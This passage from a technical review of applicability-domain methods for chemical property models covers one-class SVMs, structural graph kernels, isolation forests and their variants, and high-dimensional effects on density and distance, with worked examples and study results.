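s(q) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖q − xᵢ‖²/2h²) = (2πh²)^(d/2) f(q),

where f is the KDE with bandwidth h. The score is then a kernel density estimate up to a constant. Only the threshold is missing, because any ρ at or above the highest training score solves the optimisation equally well, so a user has to set a cut-off separately.

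Lowering nu raises the cap on the weights and lets them become unequal. The dual minimises half the weighted average of the scores at the training points. Moving a little weight from a high-scoring point to a low-scoring one reduces this average, so the minimisation shifts weight from the crowded middle of the data to the edges and isolated points, until all the support vectors below the cap have the same score.

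For the five training inputs and a kernel of width 1, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the weights are:

| Nu | Points 1 and 4 | Points 2 and 3 | Point 10 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | not determined |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.386 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.321 |

At nu = 0.2 the cap is 1, which no weight reaches. The solution stays the same for every nu up to about 0.62, where the cap falls to the weight of the point at 10. All five points are support vectors and score 0.321, although the KDE with the same bandwidth gives the point at 2 more than twice the density of the point at 10. Because points on the boundary have equal scores by construction, a one-class SVM with a small nu is a poor way to rank queries by density. The point at 10 also has the largest weight, which is a problem if it is a recording error.

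The query at 2.5 is in the middle of the cluster, but its score is only

2 × 0.259 × 0.325 + 2 × 0.081 × 0.882 = 0.310,

and the rule refuses it. The accepted region consists of the interval from 1 to 2, the interval from 3 to 4 and practically nothing else but the point 10 itself. The kernel is too narrow. Most of the weight sits on the points 1 and 4, and their bumps have faded to a third of their height by the time they reach 2.5. A KDE with the same bandwidth has no such dip, since it gives the points 2 and 3 their full share.

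Widening the kernel, with nu still at 0.2, gives:

| Width | Weights on 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | Threshold | Query 2.5 | Query 7 | Query 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26, 0.08, 0.08, 0.26, 0.32 | 0.321 | 0.310 (refuse) | 0.006 (refuse) | 0.284 (refuse) |
| 2 | 0.30, 0, 0, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.401 | 0.455 (accept) | 0.229 (refuse) | 0.387 (refuse) |
| 5 | 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.640 (accept) | 0.661 (accept) | 0.580 (refuse) |

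At width 2, the region is the interval from 1 to 4 plus a narrow interval just below 10, which describes the data reasonably well. At width 5, the region is the interval from 1 to 10, the same as the bounding box, and the query in the gap scores higher than the one in the cluster.

The behaviour at extreme kernel widths is the same for any training data. As the kernel narrows, the vectors for any two distinct training points in the kernel's feature space approach a right angle, the weights become equal, and the rule accepts only the training points. As the kernel widens, if nu is too small to leave any training point outside, the region approaches the smallest ball that encloses the training data in the original features. For training data on a ring, that ball includes the empty centre.

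### Choosing the width and nu

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a one-class SVM has only familiar examples, so cross-validation can count how often it wrongly rejects familiar inputs but not how often it wrongly accepts unfamiliar ones. Choosing the settings with the fewest false rejections favours a kernel that is much too wide. The training data are even less informative, because no training point is outside the boundary in any row of the table above. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* left the choice of kernel width as an open problem.

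Nu cannot be chosen independently of the width, although its direct meaning makes it look easier to set. In the example at width 2, a user who regards the point at 10 as an error might set nu to 0.2 because that point makes up a fifth of the data, but the point stays on the boundary until nu exceeds 0.5.

One remedy is to set nu to the false rejection rate the user will tolerate, say 5%, and choose the narrowest kernel whose rejection rate on held-out points stays close to it. Narrow kernels clearly fail this test, but borderline results are noisy with only about 100 held-out points. Resetting the threshold afterwards from held-out scores, as Bates and colleagues describe, also helps, because the kernel width and nu then affect only the shape of the region, not its false rejection rate.

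A user can also use artificial background points to compare settings, as Steinwart and colleagues do. This penalises kernels that are too wide. In many dimensions, however, very few uniformly distributed points fall near the boundary.

For applicability domains, the measured values of the training chemicals are a third source of information. CIMtools, a software package for modelling chemical reactions, uses them to tune distance-based and other domain rules by cross-validation. It can maximise either the difference in RMSE between refused and accepted cases, or the average of the share of reliable predictions accepted and the share of unreliable ones refused. A prediction again counts as unreliable if its error is more than three times the RMSE. A user could choose the width and nu in the same way, and Kaneko's method, which tunes settings on the curve of error against coverage, has the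 same purpose. But there may be very few unreliable cases. If errors were normally distributed, a training set of 378 chemicals would contain about one error above three times the RMSE. With heavier tails there would be more, but probably not many. A domain tuned this way also has to be retuned if the model changes.

The default settings of scikit-learn's one-class SVM do not suit every dataset. The software sets h² to half the product of the number of features and their variance. For standardised features, this makes the typical distance between two training points equal to two widths, whatever the number of features, but it does not account for clusters. In the five-point example, the width is 2.24. With the default nu of 0.5, the model accepts the interval from 1 to 4 and leaves the point at 10 just outside, which is about the best answer available. But on a large training set, nu = 0.5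 puts about half of the data outside, so it has to be changed if the aim is to refuse 5% of familiar queries.

The method still depends on the choice of coordinates. The Gaussian kernel uses distances between points in the original feature space, so taking the logarithm of a feature changes which queries the rule accepts.

### A domain for metal-binding molecules

Baskin, Kireeva and Varnek introduced the one-class SVM to applicability domains in 2010. They defined the domain as a density level set in descriptor space and used the one-class SVM to find its boundary. They applied it to models that predict stability constants, the equilibrium constants that measure how strongly organic molecules bind alkaline-earth metal ions, such as magnesium and calcium, in water. Data for such models are scarce. The data set in *QSPR ensemble modelling of alkaline-earth metal complexation* (Solov’ev, Kireeva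 and colleagues, 2013) had 284 molecules for calcium and only 147 for strontium.

Baskin and colleagues used the domain to improve these models' performance and argued that accuracy can be proved to be higher inside a dense region than outside it. That argument concerns the property being predicted as well as the inputs, so it does not follow from how the one-class SVM works.

They considered it an advantage that their domain depends only on the training set and its initial pool of descriptors, so every model built on the same data has the same domain. This is convenient when a prediction averages many models that use different descriptors. But it also gives a linear model and a nearest-neighbour model the same domain, even though they extrapolate very differently, and descriptors that none of the models uses can still make a molecule look unfamiliar.

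They also listed the ability to handle a huge number of descriptors as an advantage. The optimisation needs only the n × n table of kernel values, whose size does not depend on the number of descriptors. The entries can also be similarities computed directly from pairs of molecular structures, without descriptors.

### Domains built on molecular structures

*Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models* (Fechner, Jahn and colleagues, 2010) tested domains of this kind in virtual screening, where a model ranks a large library of molecules by predicted activity so that chemists can test only the top of the list. The study used three kernels that compare molecules as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. All three start from the similarity of individual atoms in properties such as electric charge and ring membership.

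The optimal assignment kernel pairs the atoms of one molecule with those of the other to maximize the total similarity of the paired atoms and their surroundings. It then rescales the total so that identical molecules score 1. A flexible version also compares the positions that neighbouring atoms can reach when bonds rotate. The marginalized graph kernel compares all the chains of atoms that a walk along the bonds could produce, weighting each chain by its probability. Rings make the number of chains infinite, but long chains have low probabilities, so the sum converges and can be computed without listing the chains.

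For each kernel, Fechner and colleagues trained a regression model on molecules with measured activity against one protein, then ranked a separate library of known active molecules and decoys (molecules presumed inactive). The proteins were thrombin (88 training molecules), factor Xa (290) and the growth-factor receptor PDGFRβ (79). They compared three domain scores. The first was the average kernel similarity to the training molecules. The second weighted that average by each molecule's importance in the regression model and gave nearly the same results. The third was the one-class SVM score with default settings.

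The table compares the area under the ROC curve for the whole library with the area for the half with the best domain scores. This area is the probability that a random active molecule ranks above a random decoy.

| Protein and kernel | Whole library | Best half, average similarity | Best half, one-class SVM | Actives kept by one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin, assignment | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 11 of 24 |
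| Thrombin, flexible | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 10 of 24 |
| Thrombin, marginalized | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 11 of 24 |
| Factor Xa, assignment | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 58 of 64 |
| Factor Xa, flexible | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 59 of 64 |
| Factor Xa, marginalized | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 55 of 64 |
| PDGFRβ, assignment | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 76 of 124 |
| PDGFRβ, flexible | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 67 of 124 |
| PDGFRβ, marginalized | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 51 of 124 |

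The ranking improved in all nine cases, and greatly for thrombin. But the optimised weights of the one-class SVM added very little. Except for thrombin with the flexible kernel, the one-class SVM's result was within 0.02 of that from the plain average similarity. It also roughly doubled the computing time, because it is a second model to evaluate, whereas the average similarity is computed in the same loop as the prediction.

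The filter that produced this improvement also removed more than half of the thrombin actives. Fechner and colleagues argue that the model ranked molecules outside the domain no better than at random, so it would not have found those actives anyway. This is a fair defence of the filter, but a chemist who needs those molecules still has a reason to find another model.

For factor Xa, the domain score was a good predictor of activity. The 200 molecules with the highest one-class SVM scores under the assignment kernel included 56 of the 64 actives, whereas a random 200 would include about 6. The actives in the library evidently resembled the training molecules much more than the decoys did, so rejecting unfamiliar molecules also selected for actives. This does not inflate the areas in the table, because a random ranking scores 0.5 whatever the mix of actives and decoys, but it would inflate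 any count of actives found.

A stricter domain sometimes made the ranking worse. With only 100 factor Xa molecules left, the area fell to 0.61 for the assignment kernel and 0.42 for the flexible one. The models wrongly ranked some of the molecules most like the training set, possibly because a small change in structure caused a large change in activity (an activity cliff), which no score based on similarity can detect. The marginalized kernel stayed close to 0.5 for factor Xa, about the level of chance, at nearly every cut-off, so restricting the domain to familiar molecules did not help it.

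The boundary of the one-class SVM did not work as a cut-off. For all nine combinations of protein and kernel, the reported range of screening scores, measured relative to the threshold, lay at or below zero, so the trained rule would have rejected nearly the whole library. Fechner and colleagues used the score only to rank molecules, found no default cut-off that worked in every case, and suggested discarding the lower-scoring half. They derived this rule of thumb from the same three screens, so it still needs to be tested on others.

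Part of the trouble with cut-offs comes from the scale of the scores. The scores were computed with LibSVM, which makes the weights add up to νn instead of 1. With the assignment kernel, the lowest screening scores were −15.7 for thrombin, −55.4 for factor Xa and −17.1 for PDGFRβ. Dividing these by νn, with the default ν of 0.5, gives −0.36, −0.38 and −0.43.

### What a structural kernel buys and costs

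A structural kernel removes the need to choose and scale descriptors of the whole molecule. It also lets the model and the domain rule use the same measure of similarity. If a model compares molecules by their graphs but its domain rule uses molecular weight and a few other descriptors, the rule may accept a molecule whose graph is quite unlike any in the training set.

The user still chooses features, but does so through the kernel and the atom properties behind it, where the choice is harder to inspect. For the same PDGFRβ library, the area was 0.58 with one kernel and 0.25 with another. The three kernels also cannot distinguish stereoisomers, molecules with the same bonds but a different arrangement in space, so a stereoisomer of a training molecule looks completely familiar even if its activity is very different.

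Ranking queries by average similarity also risks accepting a query in a gap between clusters. When k(x, x) = 1, the squared distance in kernel space from a query to the mean of the training set is a constant minus twice the average similarity, so ranking by average similarity is equivalent to ranking by distance to the mean. A narrow Gaussian kernel avoids this problem because its value falls quickly with distance. The structural kernels of Fechner and colleagues hardly fall off, with average similarities between the library and the training set ranging from about 0.5 to 0.9, and their formula has no bandwidth to adjust. One could add a bandwidth by replacing k with exp(−(1 − k)/h²), which is a Gaussian kernel on distances in kernel space, but then h has to be chosen.

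Optimal assignment does not always give a valid kernel, since its table of values can have negative eigenvalues. Fechner and colleagues found that these were usually above −0.0001, too close to zero to matter in practice. A set of molecular graphs has no natural volume, so even at nu = 1 the score is an average similarity and not a probability density. Defining the smallest region that contains 95% of the distribution therefore requires a way to measure the size of a set of molecules, which again means choosing a background.

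The most practical drawback is computation time. Comparing two lists of numbers takes very little, but matching the atoms of two molecules means solving a small optimisation problem, and training needs the result for every pair. A training set of 10,000 molecules has about 50 million pairs. Each query must then be compared with every support vector, and with nu = 0.5 at least half of the training set are support vectors.

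## Isolation forests

An isolation forest scores a query by how few random cuts separate it from the training points. It uses no distance, kernel or density estimate. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced it in *Isolation Forest* (2008) to find anomalies within a data set. They reasoned that anomalies are few and different, so random cuts isolate them early.

To build one tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample of the training points. It picks a feature at random, then picks a cut value uniformly at random between that feature's lowest and highest values in the subsample. Points below the cut go into one branch and the rest into the other. The algorithm repeats these steps within each branch, using the range of the points in that branch, until the branch holds a single point or reaches a depth limit. The limit is the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, rounded up. *Revisiting randomized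 choices in isolation forests* (2021) reports that the original suggestion was 100 trees, each built on 256 points drawn without replacement, which makes the limit 8 cuts.

A query follows the cuts down each tree until it reaches a leaf, where the cutting stopped. Its path length h is the number of cuts on the way. If the depth limit left m training points together in that leaf, the algorithm adds c(m), an estimate of the further cuts needed to separate them:

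c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i.

This is the average depth of a leaf in a tree of n points if each cut is equally likely to fall in any of the gaps between neighbouring points. With E[h] for the average path over all trees and n for the subsample size, the score is

s(q) = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)).

For 256 points, c is about 10.2, so an average path length of 4 gives a score of 0.76 and a length of 10.2 gives 0.5. Unlike a density, the score is higher for more unusual queries.

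An isolation forest doesn't need standardised features, because rescaling a feature linearly moves the cuts along with the points. Taking a logarithm changes the scores, because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between points. Irrelevant features count as much as relevant ones, since the algorithm picks among all features with equal probability.

### What the subsample is for

Subsampling limits each query to 8 cuts per tree, or 800 in a forest of 100 trees, however large the training set is. A directly computed KDE takes more computation as the training set grows.

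Subsampling also counters masking, in which clustered anomalies make one another harder to detect. Suppose 50 of 10,000 training points are near-copies of one faulty record. A tree built on all the data needs several cuts to separate one of them from the others. A subsample of 256 contains one or two of them on average, which are much easier to isolate. Subsampling also widens the space between anomalies and the ordinary points near them, so fewer ordinary points get high scores because they are close to an anomaly.

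This thinning is a drawback for an applicability domain. If 20 of the 10,000 training molecules form a small but genuine family, about 60% of the trees contain none of them. In those trees, the path of a new family member depends entirely on other molecules, even though the predictive model was trained on all 20. Subsampling matters less when the training set is small. For the fish model's 378 chemicals, each tree would use about two thirds of the data.

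*Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest* (Ting, 2010) describes the score as based on mass, the number of training points in a region regardless of the region's size. Two clusters of 1,000 points have the same mass even if one is eight times as wide as the other. A density cut-off would refuse predictions mostly in the wide cluster, while an isolation forest treats the two about equally.

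The measures also disagree about a tight group of 20 points next to a loose cluster of 1,000. The group has higher density but lower mass, and Ting argues that the group is more likely to be anomalous. That makes sense for a burst of fraudulent card payments, but is less obviously right for a domain rule, because 20 closely related training molecules may be enough for a model to predict another one like them.

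### Queries in gaps and beyond the training range

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact average path for one feature, for trees that use every training point and have no depth limit. With the points sorted from x₁ to xₙ,

E[h(xᵢ)] = Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = 2 to i, plus Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ), summed over j = i + 1 to n.

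Each term is the chance that the cut in a given gap lies on the path to xᵢ, which happens only if that gap is cut before any gap nearer to xᵢ.

In the example with training inputs at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the average path to the point at 10 is 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1 = 1.38 cuts. Two thirds of the trees isolate it with their first cut, because the gap from 4 to 10 covers six of the nine units between 1 and 10. The average paths to the points at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2.50, 3.25, 3.36 and 2.83 cuts.

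A query always ends in the leaf of some training point. As Zheng and colleagues also show, the average path of a query between two training points is a linear interpolation of theirs. Halfway between 4 and 10, it is (2.83 + 1.38)/2 = 2.11. With c(5) = 2.57, the scores are:

| Query | Leaf where it ends | Average path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| 2.5 | 2 or 3 | 3.30 | 0.41 |
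| 7 | 4 or 10 | 2.11 | 0.57 |
| 10.5 | 10 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.38 | 0.69 |

All cuts fall within the training range, so no cut can separate 10.5 from 1,000, and both get the same score. The query at −1,000 ends in the same leaf as the training point at 1 and counts as more normal than 7.

The query at 7 counts as more normal than 10.5, although it is six times as far from its nearest training point. Because of the interpolation, a query in a gap cannot score worse than the worse of the two training points beside it. With one feature, a rule that accepts every training point therefore accepts every query.

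The isolated point at 10 gets its high score only because it is in the training data. Without it, every query above 4 falls in the same leaf as 4 and scores 0.56. Removing the only training point near a query at 10 would therefore lower that query's score from 0.69 to 0.56 and make it look less anomalous, whereas a domain rule should treat a query as more anomalous when the training data near it is removed.

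Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Forest*, trace this problem to the method's purpose, which is to find anomalies already in the data. When all the training data are normal, an anomalous query gets a short path only if some training point happens to be extreme in the same way. An ordinary query that resembles that training point gets the same short path.

An isolation forest can miss a lone point in the gap between two groups of ordinary points, even when the lone point is in the training data. Zheng and colleagues prove that the lone point has the shortest path only if the gap on each side is wide enough, and that the required width grows roughly with the square root of the number of ordinary points. For evenly spaced points in two equal groups, their formula gives a required gap of about 11 times the spacing between points when there are 100 points, and about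 100 times when there are 10,000. The average distance to the two nearest neighbours singles out the lone point once the gap exceeds 1.5 times the spacing, whatever the number of points. But an isolation forest doesn't require choosing k, the number of neighbours, and Zheng and colleagues show that a bad choice of k can make the neighbour distance miss anomalies too.

With several features, a query can end in the shallow leaves of different training points in different trees, so it can score as more anomalous than any training point. But once a query is outside the training range of a feature, moving it farther out along that feature never changes its score.

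Sternby and colleagues remedy this by creating empty leaves. The upper part of each tree divides its subsample into portions of reasonable size without isolating single points. Below that, the algorithm places cuts outside the range of the points in the branch, which leaves all the training points on one side and an empty leaf on the other. A query that ends in an empty leaf near the top of the tree gets a short path. At the top of the tree, these cuts can lie up to one standard deviation beyond the range of the training data. Queries farther out than that again score alike, but they already lie beyond every outer cut on that feature.

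Other variants score a point by the density of training points in its leaf instead of by path length. *Isolation forests* (2021) tests such scores, and *PIDForest* (2019) also scores leaves by how sparse they are. In the five-point example, the leaf containing 7 is 4.75 units long on average, while the leaf containing 10 is 3 units long if it ends at the edge of the training range. Each leaf holds one training point, so a density score would rank 7 as more unusual than 10.5, but it would still give 10.5 and 1,000 the same score.

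### Cuts parallel to the axes

Each cut uses a single feature, so with two features every cut is a vertical or horizontal line. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, show that this makes a query's score depend on its direction from the centre of the data as well as its distance. For a round normal cloud centred at (0, 0), a query near (4, 0) meets many more cuts than one near (3, 3), although the two are about equally far from the centre. The cuts that divide the crowded middle of the cloud extend outwards along the axes and lengthen the path of any query near an axis.

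With two clusters, centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands cross in the empty corners near (0, 0) and (10, 10). The forest gives both corners low scores, as if they contained clusters. An early cut halfway along the first feature puts a query at (10, 10) in the same branch as the cluster at (10, 0). Later cuts on the second feature can fall only within that cluster's narrow range, so none can land in the wide gap between the cluster and the query. The bounding box includes the same empty corners when two features are correlated.

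Hariri and colleagues' extended isolation forest cuts in random directions instead. At each step it draws a vector v, with every coordinate from a standard normal distribution, and a point p from within the range of the data in the branch. A query q goes left if

(q − p) · v ≤ 0,

and right otherwise. Setting all but one coordinate of v to zero gives back the standard forest, and setting fewer to zero gives versions in between.

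The ghost clusters disappear. Hariri and colleagues built forests on 2,000 points from the two clusters and scored them together with 200 added anomalies. The area under the ROC curve was 0.869 for the standard forest and 0.999 for the extended one. For points scattered around a sine wave, which the standard forest treated as one large rectangle, the area rose from 0.809 to 0.924. On real benchmark data the gains were smaller, from 0.003 to 0.064 on four data sets. (The results printed for a fifth are identical to those for the sine wave, which is probably a copying error.)

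The extended forest does not fix the other weaknesses. With one feature there is only one direction to cut, so it is identical to the standard forest and gives the same five scores as in the table above. Hariri and colleagues found that, with more features, the average score rises with distance from the centre of a cloud but then levels off, because the whole cloud resembles a single point from far away.

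Random directions also make the method depend on the features' units again. If one feature has a much larger range than the others, it dominates every slanted cut, so the user has to standardise the features first. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) deliberately creates this kind of imbalance by tilting the cuts more often towards some axes than others, which makes unusual values of chosen features easier or harder to isolate. A chemist could use this to give more weight to the features that matter most for the property being predicted, but would first have to know which features those are.

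### Software and current use

The R package applicable offers an isolation forest as a domain rule. According to tidymodels' *Fit an isolation forest to estimate an applicability domain*, the package scores the training set with the finished forest, then reports each query's score and its percentile among the training scores. A percentile is easier to interpret than a raw score, but the training points helped to build the trees. An isolated training point can therefore score worse than a new query at the same place would, as the point at 10 does. Computing the percentile from held-out points, as Bates and colleagues describe, avoids this problem.

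The settings are also worth checking because the package relies on isotree, whose defaults differ from those originally suggested. The isotree manual, *Isolation-Based Outlier Detection* (Cortes, 2024), explains how to match the 100 trees and 256 points that scikit-learn uses. By default, scikit-learn rejects queries that score above 0.5, a cut-off with no fixed relation to the false rejection rate. In the five-point example, it would reject the training points at 1 and 10.

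Recent work in chemistry seems to make little use of isolation forests to define domains. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a Python library for working with molecules, has 11 domain rules. Its description lists nearest-neighbour distance, bounding boxes, the convex hull and leverage, among others, but not isolation forests. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption*, a 2026 toxicity study, used the applicable package, but with its leverage rule.

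### Removing outliers from thermodynamic data

Trinh, Lasala and colleagues (2023) report the most detailed chemical test in *On the Development of Descriptor-Based Machine Learning Models for Thermodynamic Properties*. Their data set contained the enthalpy of formation (the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements) for 1,785 molecules, each with 2,506 descriptors. The predictive model was a lasso, a linear regression that sets many of its coefficients to zero.

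They compared three anomaly scores, all with scikit-learn's default settings:

- the isolation forest score;
- random-forest confidence, which is the standard deviation of the predictions that the individual trees of a random forest make for a molecule;
- the average distance to the three nearest neighbours on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar molecules close together.

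For each score, Trinh and colleagues removed the most anomalous 10%, 30% or 50% of the molecules, split the rest 80/20 into training and test sets, and fitted the lasso. They averaged the results over five splits. Removing 30% of the molecules reduced the mean absolute error on the test set by a factor of 1.6 with the isolation forest, 2.5 with random-forest confidence and 1.1 with the map distance.

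The unusual molecules were removed before the data were split into training and test sets, so the experiment tests data cleaning more than the refusal of queries. The improvement may come partly from training without outliers that distort the model and partly from an easier test set, and the design cannot separate the two effects. A test of a domain rule would have kept the unusual molecules in the test set.

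The comparison also favours random-forest confidence because it uses the measured enthalpies as well as the descriptors. Molecules with extreme enthalpies tended to get poor confidence scores, so removing low-confidence molecules also removed many of the extreme values that the model had to predict. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the method's lead. The isolation forest uses only the descriptors, so its factor of 1.6 is more relevant to a rule based on inputs alone. The map distance is hard to use for new queries, since standard t-SNE places only the molecules it was fitted to.

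The isolation forest found chemically sensible outliers. Random-forest confidence also flagged several of them, such as large silicon and halogen compounds, which were rare in the data. But the molecules with the highest anomaly scores often had smaller errors than some with lower scores. These errors are weak evidence of how well the lasso would predict new molecules of those kinds, because Trinh and colleagues had fitted it to the same molecules, and a linear model can fit an isolated training point closely.

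The default settings also limit the method when there are so many descriptors. With 100 trees and 8 cuts per tree, the cuts on a molecule's paths can involve at most 800 of the 2,506 descriptors. Trinh and colleagues then used only random-forest confidence to examine test molecules and entirely new species, so they did not directly test the isolation forest as a rule for refusing queries.

Yu and colleagues tested the isolation forest on queries in their benchmark of crystal-property networks. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.502, about chance level and slightly below the Gaussian mixture's 0.513. The best of the 15 scores they compared averaged only 0.531.

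The isolation forest also responded weakly to a loss of accuracy. In the 153 settings where the network was less accurate on withheld materials than on familiar ones, the area for the isolation forest rose by 0.185 with each tenfold increase in the ratio of the network's error on withheld materials to its error on familiar ones. The area for a score based on cosine similarity to the nearest training material rose by 0.598.

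## What happens when there are many features

The fish model has five features, but chemists often compute hundreds of descriptors for each molecule, and the thermodynamic data of Trinh and colleagues had 2,506. The term "curse of dimensionality" is often used for three separate effects of having so many features. Density becomes harder to estimate, distances between points become more alike, and the data no longer fall where the density is highest. More data mainly help with the first effect, and the other two would remain even if the density were known exactly.

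### Estimating the density

The squared error of a KDE with n training points and d features falls at best as n^(−4/(4 + d)), so halving it takes at least 2^((4 + d)/4) times as much data. That factor is 2.4 with one feature, 4.8 with five, 11 with ten and 67 million with 100. Switching estimators does not help in general. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation* state that no estimator converges faster over all densities with the same smoothness, and Chen adds that only extra smoothness would allow a better rate.

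Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, converted the rate into sample sizes. Estimating the density at the centre of a standard normal distribution with a relative mean squared error below 0.1 (a typical error of about a third of the true value) takes 4 points with one feature, 768 with five and 842,000 with ten. By this standard, the fish model's 378 chemicals are too few even for its five features. *The curse of dimensionality*, a page of teaching notes, calculates that matching the accuracy of 100 points with one feature takes 3,981 points with five features and 63,096 with eight. In simulations in *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation* (Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard, 2021), a kernel method with 100,000 points struggled beyond five dimensions when the data had no simpler structure to exploit.

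These figures may be too pessimistic for a domain rule. Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that measuring absolute instead of squared error substantially reduces the number of samples required. The Carnegie Mellon University notes describe precise estimation in high dimensions as hopeless, but describe any estimate that finds the regions holding most of the probability as good enough, which is close to what a domain rule needs. One way to find these regions is to fix the bandwidth and estimate the blurred density instead of the true one. The error then shrinks roughly as √(log n / n) whatever the number of features. However, the constant in front grows quickly as the bandwidth gets smaller, and a large bandwidth fills in the gaps that the rule is supposed to find.

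In another respect, the table is too optimistic, because it covers only the density at the centre. The cut-off goes at the edge of the region containing 95% of the distribution. For a normal distribution with five features, the density at that edge is 1/253 of the density at the centre, so at the same bandwidth the relative variance of the estimate is about 253 times as large.

### Distances become alike

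Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved the standard result on distances. Take a fixed number of training points and a query independent of them, and let D be the distance from the query to a training point. Suppose that for some power p

variance of (Dᵖ / average of Dᵖ) → 0

as the number of features grows. Then, for any ε above zero, the probability that the farthest training point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest one tends to 1. The proof is short. The ratio in brackets has an average of 1 and a vanishing variance, so it approaches 1 for every training point at once, including the nearest and the farthest.

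When features are independent and standard normal, the distances between points vary less, relative to their average, as the number of features d grows. The squared distance between two points has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √(2/d), which is 63% with five features and 14% with 100. The distance itself is close to √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1. With 100 features, about 95% of pairs are between 12 and 16 apart.

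Distances become much more alike with only ten or twenty features. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points with uniform, independent features. With one feature, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from a query as the nearest. With ten features it was about 10 times as far, and with twenty, 4 times. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) shows that collecting more data as features are added doesn't stop distances from becoming alike unless the sample grows exponentially with the number of features.

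Distances can become alike even when features are correlated. In one example from Beyer and colleagues, each feature equals half the previous one plus fresh noise, so every feature correlates with every other. Distances became alike almost exactly as fast as with independent features. The effect depends on whether the added features bring new variation. If every feature is a copy of the first, the points lie on a line, and adding features multiplies all distances by the same factor. In the simulation, 100 features behaved like two when they were all combinations of the same two numbers.

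Clustered data avoid the concentration of distances for a different reason. If the cluster centres differ in a fixed share of the features, squared distances between clusters grow in proportion to those within clusters, so the relative spread of distances never shrinks to zero. The query must fall inside a cluster, because a query outside all of them can be almost equally far from each one.

Real data often fall in between. Beyer and colleagues took about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers derived from its colours. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images were no more than three times as far from the query as the nearest one. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger, in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, objected that the case against nearest neighbours rests on overly restrictive assumptions. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, since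 Beyer and colleagues accept that nearest neighbours remain meaningful when data are clustered. Beyer and colleagues advise comparing the nearest distance with the average distance on one's own data.

Having many features also harms a domain rule less than a search for the nearest neighbour. The rule compares the query's score with the scores of ordinary queries, so it does not have to distinguish the nearest training point from the farthest. If ordinary scores hardly vary, a modestly higher score can stand out, depending on how the novelty is spread over the features.

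Suppose the training distribution is standard normal with known density, and the cut-off refuses 5% of ordinary queries. The table gives the share of novel queries refused when their average is shifted by 5 standard deviations in a single feature, and when it is shifted by 0.5 standard deviations in every feature.

| Features | Shift of 5 in one feature | Shift of 0.5 in every feature |
|---|---|---|
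| 10 | 96% | 14% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 14% | practically 100% |

The shift in a single feature adds 25 to the average squared distance from the mean regardless of the number of features, d, while the random variation in that distance grows as √(2d). The shift in every feature adds 0.25d, which grows faster than the variation. Extra features therefore make novelty easier to detect if they carry some sign of it, and harder if they are irrelevant. Irrelevant features also cause refusals. If only ten of 1,000 features matter for the property, the rule refuses 5% of ordinary queries almost at random with respect to those ten.

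### The densest point is not a typical one

For a standard normal distribution with d features, the logarithm of the density is

ln p(x) = −(d/2) ln 2π − ½‖x‖².

For a standard normal distribution with d features, the average of ‖x‖² is d, so the average log density is d/2 below its peak. With 100 features the gap is 50, so the density at a typical point is about 2 × 10⁻²² of the density at the centre. Yet 95% of points lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from the centre, and the chance of drawing a point within 5 of the centre is about 10⁻¹⁵.

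With many features, almost no samples from a standard normal distribution lie near the centre, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume. A thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to r^(d−1), where d is the number of features, while the density falls as exp(−r²/2). Their product peaks at r = √(d − 1), or 9.95 with 100 features, so most samples lie at about that distance from the centre.

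The density level set containing 95% of this distribution is the whole ball of radius 11.15, including its nearly empty middle. It is still the smallest region with that share, because the part within 8.6 of the centre is only about 5 × 10⁻¹² of the ball's volume. If novel queries are spread uniformly, including the middle lets in almost none of them, but it lets in many if they are concentrated there.

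Distance rules, such as nearest-neighbour, would also rate the centre as the most familiar place. With 1,000 training points, the nearest one is about 7.8 away from the centre but about 11.4 away from an ordinary query. That rating isn't necessarily a mistake for an applicability domain, because a query can be unlike any sample and still be easy to predict. In linear regression, for example, predictions vary least at the mean of the training data.

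### The images that scored too well

The gap between density and typical data became widely known through deep generative models, neural networks that learn a probability density for images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested Bishop's old proposal to refuse inputs with low density. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

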